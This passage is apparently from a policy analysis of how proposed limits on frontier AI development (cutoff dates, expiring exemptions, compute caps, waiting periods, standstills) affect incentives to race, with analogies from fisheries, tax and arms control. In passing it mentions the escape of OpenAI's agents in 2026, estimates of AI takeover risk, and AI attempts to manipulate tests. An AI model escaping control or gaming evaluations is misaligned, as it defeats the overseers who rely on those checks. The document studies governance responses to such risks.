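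China's foreign ministry called the September proposal "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this response partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. Singer doubts this position will last, and thinks it may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. According to Mahmood, China's spy chief has already warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule.

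The suspicion that limits protect the leaders is older than the debate about AI. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. At the only official AI safety talks between the United States and China, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This account may be one-sided, because McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the time and favours tighter controls. But China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes the same attitude more sympathetically. In its account, China chose to pursue self-sufficiency because the alternative was to accept indefinite American dominance in advanced technology.

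### Promises and inspections

A leader could try to reassure followers by promising not to exploit its position. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such promises can fail even when both sides would gain from keeping them. Suppose two countries will divide $100 billion a year in gains from AI. If they race, the leader can expect $65 billion and the follower $35 billion, but racing costs each of them $5 billion, leaving $60 billion and $30 billion. Both would do better to skip the race and agree to split the gains 65 to 35. But the agreement stops the follower from catching up. Once ahead, the leader could insist on 80 to 20, and nobody could enforce the original deal. A follower that expects this will prefer to race, because it would get $30 billion from racing and only $20 billion from the agreement.

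This commitment problem also affects the leader. If a ceiling lets the follower catch up, the leader gives up its advantage in return for a promise the follower may not keep.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that governments bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because the terms will bind them for longer. Entrenchment is therefore a more serious objection to a permanent limit than to one that expires in three years.

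A country may refuse a limit because of the inspections it requires, whether that country is ahead or behind. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries keep paying for arms races, even though they could save money by agreeing to stop, because inspections that reveal enough to prove a country is complying may also reveal enough to help a rival attack it. They find this dilemma in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

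AI limits face the same difficulty, because inspectors checking a limit on training might need to know where a country's chips are and what they are being used for. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones recently hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex and considerably damaged Russia's AI programme. A government that reads this will hesitate to hand over a list of its data centres. If Coe and Vaynman's explanation applies to China, better terms will not persuade it to sign until inspections are also safer. In 2024 China raised access to chips, which fits the entrenchment argument somewhat better, but those talks never got as far as the subject of inspectors.

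### Would followers refuse or race first?

So far China has refused, though no government has offered it a specific limit to sign. Mahmood doubts that China would agree, because no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology in a way that held back the weaker one's development or took away the stronger one's advantage. That claim is too sweeping, since Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the American or British one in 1922 because it would have fallen further behind in an open race. Mahmood also allows that a country may lock in a disadvantage once it decides it cannot win, which covers Japan's case.

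Whether a follower signs therefore depends as much on what it expects without a deal as on the deal's terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat could also pressure a follower into accepting an unequal deal. In the example above, the follower preferred racing, worth 30, to a deal worth 20. If trade restrictions would reduce the value of racing to 15, it should sign, but it would have a reason to leave once it no longer feared them.

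Chinese companies are less likely to race before a limit. They are already trying to catch up and don't have enough chips, so news of a coming limit would not let them go much faster (Δq in the earlier formula is small). They could more easily buy extra chips at the last minute, as they did in 2023. A follower that started late but has plenty of chips, such as a rich American company, is more likely to race.

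### The reported demand for a two-year lead

On 2 November 2026, Pakistan's Express Tribune ran Mahmood's article under a subheading that said Washington now wants a two-year lead before talking to Beijing. The article attributes this to "US policymakers", without naming an official or a document. The size of the lead is also ambiguous, because Mahmood puts the current lead at six to twelve months and writes that policymakers want to extend it "by up to two years", which could mean a total of up to three years.

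Searches found no government statement that sets such a condition. The closest match is an article by McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who writes in a personal capacity. In the article, which predates the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire argues that much tighter export controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, and that China would then be more willing to negotiate seriously. McGuire presents the 24-month lead as something controls could achieve, not as a minimum before talks, and accepts a narrow dialogue on safety in the meantime.

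American policy doesn't fit the report either. Trump said he had discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing and would do so again when Xi visited on 24 September, so he was not waiting for a larger lead. The September summit ended without a deal on AI safety, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blames Washington, Beijing and the industry for choosing ceremony over action. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, criticises the administration for being willing to relax chip controls, which would shrink the lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, says American controls are caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between. The two-year lead looks like a strategy that some China hawks favour, not US government policy.

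If the government did adopt it, the lead itself would become a phase trigger, because talks would start when the lead reached a measured level. People usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so it can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stands still. Going from eight months to 24 would take at least 16 months, or 32 if China advanced at half the American pace. At McGuire's doubling time, American models would become 16 times as capable over the shorter wait, or 256 times over the longer one, before negotiations about their safety began.

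Officials could instead ask how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If export controls cut China's pace to a third of America's, China would need 24 months to make the progress that took the United States eight, and talks could begin at once.

The usual measure is also a poor guide to the effects of a slowdown. If the United States paused while China continued at the former American pace, the lead would stay at eight months until China caught up, then drop to zero. This helps show why tilmanr and Schaeffer would rather ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

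A trigger of this kind rewards the leader for speeding up and penalises it for pausing for safety. It also undermines the hawks' reasoning. Mahmood explains that they expect China to prefer an early deal to a more lopsided one later. But China can't get an early deal if the United States won't negotiate until its lead has grown. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly that the American effort to hold China back could cause a conflict and upend progress towards a global safety framework.

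### Haves, have-nots and smaller developers

Neither the United States nor China wants an agreement that leaves it worse off than the other. Leicht notes that Trump has shown no interest in pacing AI development and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that international rules, particularly those China has proposed, would probably hurt the United States disproportionately, because China accepts the benefits of agreements and avoids the burdens. Chinese strategists make much the same complaint about the West in arms control.

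China also speaks for countries with much less AI than it has. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Yet a two-power deal with Washington would make China one of those few. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, argues for negotiations on the grounds that there are "just two AI superpowers". In the 1960s the Soviet Union called for disarmament while helping to draft the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into two classes. Beijing might likewise accept unequal limits if it were in the favored class.

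India has more to fear from such a deal because it missed the nuclear cutoff by more than seven years. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said there that the world must avoid dividing into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Neither speech opposed safety limits, but both suggest that countries without frontier developers would ask for something in return for signing, as the non-nuclear states did in the 1960s.

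Smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have long argued that limits on AI would entrench the largest companies. In October 2023 the software foundation Mozilla published a statement warning that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Its signers included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Opinion in the industry has since shifted, and Meta AI's current chief scientist signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026.

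A limit's effect on these developers depends on what it restricts. A ceiling on capability would help them catch up. A rule against publishing the weights of strong models would remove what sets them apart, and a licence that takes a large legal department to obtain would favour bigger rivals. Small developers can therefore oppose one safety rule on the grounds that it favours the leaders, while supporting a stricter one.

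The leaders may also have selfish reasons to slow down. Mahmood suspects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, could become a cover for companies that want to spend less on loss-making expansion. However, Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and according to Leicht, some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies. Leicht also warns that if a single major developer stayed outside the agreement, the risk would be almost as high as before.

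### The case for letting leaders keep something

One reply to the entrenchment argument is that leaders have to sign too. The United States would be no more likely to accept an agreement that required American companies to delete their best models, or to share their chips equally with China, than China would be to accept an unequal one. If the leader will sign only with an exemption, a follower should compare the unequal limit with no limit, rather than with an equal limit that nobody is offering. A country that thinks uncontrolled AI might kill its citizens could accept second place if the alternative is no limit.

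This reply justifies an exemption only as large as the leader needs. A right to keep using existing models might be enough, without a right to improve them or a permanent veto. Leaders will overstate what they need, and a follower can do little to test their claims except refuse a first offer.

A second reply is that inequality may reduce the danger. Fewer developers are easier to inspect, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, five teams cause a disaster more often than two. McGuire notes that both governments want to keep AI that could help build a biological weapon away from terrorists. Some analysts would go further and formally organise the leaders. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AI and suggests alternatives, such as an "AI cartel"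 that would separate military from civilian uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* says the Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a model for AI negotiations within two or three years.

The argument works well for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. It works less well for preventing accidents, because the leaders build the most capable models and have had serious accidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Having fewer holders also gives each holder more power over everyone else, which is what the followers were worried about.

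Some agreements avoid the problem because they don't change which country is ahead. *MAD problem* recounts that in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons, and neither country had to give up a model or a chip. China Books Review proposes extending the same principle to AI-accelerated threats to biosecurity, without waiting for the two countries to become equals. Such deals don't slow anyone down, which makes them easier to sign but also means they can't replace a limit.

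### How five proposals treat existing leads

Actual proposals have had to specify what happens to models, chips and institutions that already exist. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues exempts models that predate it, which gives developers a reason to finish large ones before it takes effect. A company that fears a later amendment will ban its model might also publish the weights first, since a ban could take away a private model but not one already copied to thousands of computers.

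*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits, so any further training run on a model that predates the treaty may use at most 10^23 FLOP. This stops the model's owner from building a much stronger model from it in a single run, but the draft doesn't cap the total compute used across successive runs. An owner could therefore propose several runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each, though a new international agency would review each one in advance and could pause it.

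Under the draft treaty, countries keep the chips they have, but within 120 days they must move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into monitored facilities and give the agency a register of the chips and their locations. Companies would have a reason to stock up in advance, because more chips would still let them serve more customers. The chips might even hold their value longer than in an open race, because the treaty restricts research into better ones. The draft weakens the incentive to stock up by presuming approval for chip sales between members, which lets latecomers buy later. It presumes refusal for sales to non-members, so a country that stays out to avoid being second might get no new foreign chips.

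The draft also creates a privileged group of states. Five of the fifteen seats on the agency's council are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. These seats do not depend on AI, so no country can gain one by racing. India would have to win election for two years at a time. But the five have no veto. The council can allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests if two thirds of its members agree. That takes ten votes, and six can block it, so the permanent members can neither grant nor prevent an exception by themselves. Developers would have more reason to lobby, and to describe a general model as a medical one, than to rush.

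Setting a limit later makes any exemption for existing models less exclusive, but it also leaves more dangerous models for the exemption to cover. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. A ban on development exempts finished models unless another clause covers them. In late 2023, GPT-4 was almost alone above 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, so a cap at that level would have given one company a nearly unique exemption. By mid-2025, dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP.

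*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. It proposes limits on AI development that would be stricter for private companies than for GUARD, a single international laboratory for advanced research. A company could not win an exemption by building a large model early, because the exemption would go to GUARD. Governments would compete over who runs the laboratory, where it is and whose researchers it hires. Countries with the most experienced researchers would have an advantage, so racing before the limits took effect could still bring influence, though less than a private exemption would.

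AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* deals with existing leads partly by putting international coordination before serious domestic regulation, so American companies would not have to slow down first and hope that China followed. The group has since suggested that it may be better to start at home and then expand abroad. If every American company had to keep the same share of its compute away from developing new models, their ranking by chips would stay the same, while China would be free to catch up. China could then gain by delaying an agreement for as long as the American companies held back. Those companies would press to end the slowdown whenever China seemed close, so the timing of rule changes would again depend on the size of the lead.

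## Trigger designs that reduce the reward for racing

All five proposals leave developers some reason to hurry. Regulators of fishing, tax and building have dealt with similar rushes for decades, and drafters of AI limits could borrow several of their methods.

### Cutoff dates that have already passed

In the United States, regional fishery councils plan the rules for fishing in federal waters. A council that is discussing quotas can announce a control date to stop boat owners from building up their catch history in the meantime. It warns that anyone who enters the fishery or expands after that date may get no credit for doing so. The warning doesn't bind the council, which can later choose another date or drop the plan, so owners who fish more to earn quota can't be sure whether the extra catch will count.

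The Pacific council chose 6 November 2003 as the control date for its trawl fishery. Its quotas took effect in January 2011, and boat owners received shares based on their catches from 1994 to 2003. Companies that had fished heavily after 2003 sued, because federal law requires councils to consider present participation as well as past catches. In 2011 a district court ordered the government to reconsider the later years. The government did so but kept the original dates, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. If the companies had won, owners would have had less reason to expect the next control date to hold.

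Tax authorities can avoid a rush by changing the rate almost as soon as they announce it. In November 2015 the British government announced an extra 3 percent tax on purchases of second homes, starting on 1 April 2016. Someone buying a £300,000 flat could save £9,000 by completing the purchase in March, and sales jumped that month, then fell sharply in April. In October 2024 the government raised the surcharge to 5 percent, effective the next day, so buyers had less than a day to sign a contract at the old rate.

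Secrecy worked less well for capital gains tax, which the government raised with immediate effect in the same budget. Investors had expected an increase for months, and many had already sold assets to avoid it. AI developers would have even more time to guess that a limit was coming, because governments cannot negotiate a treaty in secret for long.

Backdating can also be unfair to people who relied on the old rule. In October 1986 Congress created an estate tax deduction for selling shares to a company's employee share plan. That December the executor Jerry Carlton bought MCI shares for about $11.2 million and sold them to MCI's plan two days later for about $10.6 million. The loss made sense only because the deduction would save the estate about $2.5 million. A year later Congress narrowed the deduction and backdated the change to October 1986. The Supreme Court upheld the backdated change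 in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), partly because Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little over a year.

A developer that had spent a billion dollars on a lawful training run could make a stronger complaint than Carlton, who had bought the shares only for the tax break. The rule could let developers finish runs they had clearly committed to before the cutoff, but that would give them a reason to sign contracts early. Backdating also helps whoever is already ahead, because developers behind it can no longer qualify.

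Inspectors would have to establish which models existed on a date months earlier. This is easy for a model that the public could already use. For an internal model, they would depend on company records, which a company that finished a week late could alter. Developers could prevent this by regularly filing a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its weights, with an outside body. The fingerprint would show that those exact weights existed when it was filed. But developers would then file fingerprints of half-trained models too, in case a cutoff came soon. Drafters would have to say how finished a model must be to count, as the naval powers did with the Mutsu.

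### Building bans while planners work

Governments sometimes ban an activity temporarily while they work out permanent rules. At Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, building was washing soil and nutrients into the lake, where they fed algae that clouded the water. From August 1981, the regional planning agency banned most building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Without a ban, owners would have had a reason to build before the plan was ready.

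The bans lasted 32 months, and landowners demanded compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban does not automatically entitle owners to payment. Justice Stevens reasoned that officials who had to pay for every delay might rush their planning or skip the ban, and that owners would then hurry to build. He also thought that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

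The owners could not use their land and received no compensation for the wait. Temporary bans often last longer than the work they were meant to protect. In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist counted almost six years without building, because a lawsuit over the finished plan led to a court order that kept the land closed.

A national government could similarly ban training runs above some size while it drafts a law. It would have to impose the ban with little notice, or developers would rush to train before the ban instead of before the law. It should also set an end date, since developers that are content with the ban might otherwise try to prolong the drafting.

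### Standstills during talks

No world government can impose a moratorium on the United States and China, so the equivalent between countries is a standstill that both accept. Trade negotiators agreed on one in 1986, at the start of the Uruguay Round of world trade talks. Governments promised not to introduce trade restrictions that broke existing rules or take trade measures that would improve their negotiating positions. A surveillance body discussed complaints but could not punish anyone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it.

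A standstill is most useful when parties would keep whatever they build during the talks, as India and Pakistan would under a fissile material treaty without limits on existing stocks. But it favours the party that is ahead, which can keep its lead by negotiating slowly. A party can also prepare in secret during a standstill, as happened during the nuclear test moratorium.

AI companies have come closest to a standstill with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own training pauses in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw these as a direct result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. But the pauses were not part of any negotiation, and neither company had promised to wait for an agreement.

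In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

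If the United States paused alone, China could catch up before the talks finished. AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take China about a year, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty took two and a half years to get from the first joint draft to entry into force.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

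Someone would also have to verify a standstill. Outside evaluators could do this at American companies. In the September essay that preceded *Part 2*, Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would inspect training processes as well as finished models, so they could notice a forbidden run before it produced a model.

Rival governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors in on those terms. AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparations, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily to convince the other. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that verification will never be perfect. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which cheating should be likely enough to be discovered, and its consequences serious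 enough, that compliance is the better strategy.

### Exemptions that run out

Limiting how long an exemption lasts makes it less valuable, which reduces the reward for rushing to get one. Congress did this after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required new tankers to have a second hull, which makes a spill less likely if the outer one breaks. Existing single-hulled tankers could keep sailing in American waters until a deadline that depended on their age and size, with the last deadline in 2015.

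Congress also prevented a late rush to order single-hulled ships. A tanker counted as existing only if its owner had ordered it before 30 June 1990, seven weeks before the act became law, and received it before 1994. The delivery deadline limited how long an owner could keep an order open.

The schedule allowed the old ships to pose a risk for up to 25 more years, but it still did better than the Clean Air Act of 1970, which exempted existing power stations from its standards for new ones without setting an end date. Many owners kept old coal plants running for decades, partly because a new plant would have faced stricter rules. An open-ended exemption can slow the replacement of the equipment that most needs replacing.

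Keeping an exemption short can prevent a rush. With the earlier model's figures, if the agreement has a 50 percent chance of taking effect, rushing is profitable when the exemption is worth more than $40 million. An exemption worth $10 million a year must therefore last no more than four years. If the chance is 90 percent, the maximum falls to a little over two years. Drafters should shorten the exemption as agreement becomes more likely.

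Developers with an exemption will ask for more time when it is about to end, and by then they may have customers who depend on the exempt model. If developers expect the government to give in, they will value a two-year exemption as if it were permanent. An exemption that shrinks in steps is harder to preserve in full with one late extension. For example, the government might let a developer run an exempt model on all its chips in the first year, half in the second and none in the third.

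### Baselines from before the talks

A similar method works for allowances. In 1990 Congress limited power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave each plant tradable emission permits. It based the number of permits on the average amount of fuel the plant had burned from 1985 to 1987, so owners could not raise their baselines once they saw the law coming. In the programme's first phase, it multiplied this average by the same emission rate for every plant, so a plant that had burned dirty coal got no more permits than a cleaner one that had used as much fuel.

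Basing limits on old figures penalises anyone who has grown since, and Congress gave extra permits to several groups of plants that pleaded special circumstances. AI companies would have a much stronger case for special treatment. If a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, its average over a three-year period that ended a year ago is only about 6 percent of its current stock.

Drafters could use the old average only to divide up a total they set separately. If every company had grown at the same rate, each would get the same share as under current figures, and governments could make the total as large as they liked. But a newcomer that had few chips three years ago would get very little, even if it was now one of the largest companies. Drafters could reserve part of the total for newcomers, though every company would then want to be classed as one.

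### Limits on how fast companies can develop AI

A rule can also slow research without setting a level that nobody may pass. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to do this, to be tried roughly in order.

The simplest design is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their working chips to serve outside customers. The group warns that companies could still stockpile training data, or have an outside firm generate it and sell it back. It therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, including any they save while serving customers. Employees could also keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

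In the second option, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to deter companies from passing off other work as safety research, since they would be giving competitors discoveries they had paid for alone. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent while auditors learned what companies needed to keep secret.

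The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth would cap risk, as estimated by outside assessors. As an example, the group thinks the cap could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, with each of three companies running a risk of about 1 percent a month.

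In the group's modelling, fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The nine-month rule slows progress less at first and more later, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. In August the group considered the risk ceiling the best of the four options if competent people ran it. By December, Lifland preferred limits on research compute for now.

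*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops the compute option. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI progress by a year. Its hypothetical company spends 64 percent of its compute on such research before the cap. If the company's chips doubled every six months, 15 percent of them would match its original research compute after about 12.5 months. Under a 5 percent cap, this would take 22 months. The company would still be behind where it would have been without a cap, but it would have a strong reason to buy chips.

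Percentage caps exempt no one, so developers have no reason to rush to qualify for an exemption. But the nine-to-one advantage over China that Parrack describes would remain under a cap that both countries adopted. In the last weeks before a cap, a developer could still switch as many chips as possible to research and postpone other work. Lowering the cap in steps from 60 percent to 15 would make the last day before each step less valuable, but the full restriction would take effect later.

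Companies would disclose how they used their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error matters little for a company spending 64 percent on capability research, but a company allowed only 5 percent could more than double its research without being caught.

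*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that expands safety research without slowing capability research, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, doing more of this safety work early cuts the risk to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. But a rule of this kind does not delay anyone's next model, so developers would have little to gain by finishing one before the rule took effect.

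### Waiting before a new model helps with research

Amodei's late-November essay lists speed limits among five principles for a law on frontier AI. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that a company with a significantly more capable new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

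Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which applies after the company trains any model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors to keep up. In November, METR had found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, while Lifland estimates the delay to AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

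| Measure | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | about 4 weeks |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation, since both used the same model.

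In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six such waits total only 84 days, and the delay in the takeoff model is less than half that.

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run also helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Lifland's modelling, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued. Lifland thinks that estimate is somewhat too low. A pause can therefore be useful for safety work even if it hardly slows capability.

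Waiting periods reward racing less than cutoffs do. A developer that finishes a model a month earlier can use it for research a month earlier, but gains nothing extra by finishing before a particular date. This holds only if the rule also covers models finished shortly before it took effect. If it exempted them, a model finished one day before the start would avoid the entire wait. That exemption would hardly matter with a 14-day wait, but with a nine-month wait it could give developers a reason to rush.

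The definition of a new model is easier to exploit. A company might release ten small improvements, none of them significant alone, or declare a model finished early to start the wait and then continue training it as an update. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, so a real rule that missed the small ones would gain less time.

A minimum gap between public releases would be easier to enforce, because anyone can see when a company launches a product. But *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. The company would keep improving its private models, and the public would know less about the most capable ones. Each release would also be a bigger improvement over the last if companies could release only once every six months. Under the nine-month research rule, by contrast,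 companies would probably sell a model long before they could use it in their own research.

### Several measures with outside evaluators

Companies will shift their effort to whatever a single limit leaves out. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps about as highly as waiting periods, or slightly higher, but describes combining them as ideal. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period takes longer to have much effect but keeps new models out of research however many chips a company buys. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a limit on pretraining loss could be added, although developers could game it if it were used alone.

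Most of these measures require audited accounts of all of a company's compute, because otherwise the company could obey the rules on the chips that auditors can see and break them on others. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes this argument about nearly every limit on research, including limits that don't mention compute. The evaluators already working at Anthropic might provide part of this evidence, but Anthropic invited them in and can ask them to leave, unless the law requires it to keep them.

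Combining measures also raises the question of how many must be triggered. Wagman suggests agreeing on several early warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research by itself, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. In response to these signs, specified development work would slow or stop before a dangerous capability arrived. This reduces the problem of what to do with existing models, because some of the signs appear before a model is finished.

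Suppose a government watches for three signs of a dangerous project, each with a 70 percent chance of detecting one and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the signs are independent and any one of them triggers the limit, the government detects 97 percent of dangerous projects but stops 27 percent of harmless ones. If it requires all three, it stops only one harmless project in a thousand but detects just 34 percent of dangerous ones, and a developer could escape the limit by hiding one sign. A compromise would be to send in inspectors when one sign appears and stop the work when two do.

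### Paying those who stop

A party that has to stop short of the limit might sign, and stop racing, if it got something in return. Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol has had a fund that helps developing countries pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Such a fund could reward companies for building a harmful factory and then asking for money to convert it. In July 1995, the fund's committee refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after July 25, 1995.

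Governments were less careful when they added HFCs to the treaty in October 2016. They set the cutoff for financial help at 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 2024 for those with later baselines. Companies therefore had more than three years to build plants that would still qualify for conversion money.

Payments can also directly encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The climate lawyer Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits were worth many times what destroying the gas cost. Only plants that had operated for several years between 2000 and 2004 could qualify, which stopped companies from building new ones for the credits. But existing plants could still produce more waste gas, and later research found that some did when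 they could earn credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

An AI agreement could offer countries that stop below the limit cheap access to the leaders' models, a guaranteed supply of chips or a share of the profits. If the offer went only to countries close to the limit, others would hurry to get close too. Dividing the benefits by population, or giving each member the same amount, would remove that incentive. It would also cost more, since most of the money would go to countries that were never going to build a frontier model, and it might not satisfy the few countries that could build one.

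The leaders could stop providing benefits once their rivals had fallen behind. Handing over chips in advance would make the promise of benefits more believable, but a country that left the agreement could use them to train its own models.

### One race under four designs

Suppose a leading company finishes a powerful model one month before governments announce a new rule. A follower is six months behind and will finish an equally good model five months after the announcement, when the leader's next, better model is also due. Either company can finish three months earlier, in month 2, by cutting tests. The rule takes effect in month 3.

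If the rule bans models this capable but permanently exempts any that exist when it takes effect, both companies have an incentive to rush. Rushing gives the follower a permanent right to a model it would otherwise never have, and gives the leader a permanent right to a second one. The table compares four alternatives. The first two keep the ban but change the exemption. The common ceiling allows models as good as the leader's current one but none better. The waiting period replaces the ban with a rule that, from month 3, nobody can use a model for AI research until three months after its training ends.

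| Design | If nobody rushes | Gain from rushing | Other incentives that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption with a cutoff on the day before the announcement | Leader keeps its model, follower never gets one | One month of use before the ban | Guess the date and finish before it; follower may refuse to join |
| Exemption for models finished before month 3, ending in month 9 | Leader uses its model until month 9, follower gets none | Seven months of use | Lobby for an extension |
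| Common ceiling | Follower catches up in month 5 | Follower catches up three months sooner; leader gets one month with its better model | Store up research for when the ceiling lifts |
| Three-month wait before research use | Lead stays at six months | Four extra months of research use | Call a model finished early; race as before |

If each extra month is worth $2 million and rushing costs $10 million, only the exemption that ends in month 9 makes rushing worthwhile, with a gain of $14 million. Ending that exemption in month 6 would reduce the gain to $8 million, too little to justify rushing. But at $4 million a month, rushing would also be worthwhile for the follower under the common ceiling ($12 million) and for both companies under the waiting period ($16 million). Only the backdated cutoff would still deter rushing.

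The backdated cutoff is also the only design in the table that gives the leader a permanent advantage. Drafters could limit that advantage by ending the leader's exemption in month 9, much as Congress combined an early cutoff with a phase-out for single-hulled tankers. Both companies would then have little reason to rush after the announcement, and the leader's advantage would last only six months after the ban began.

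Companies might still rush before the announcement. A company that expected such a rule would gain six months of exempt use by finishing in time. If it had an even chance of guessing the date correctly, its expected gain would be $6 million at the lower price, which is less than the cost of rushing, and $12 million at the higher price, which is more than that cost.
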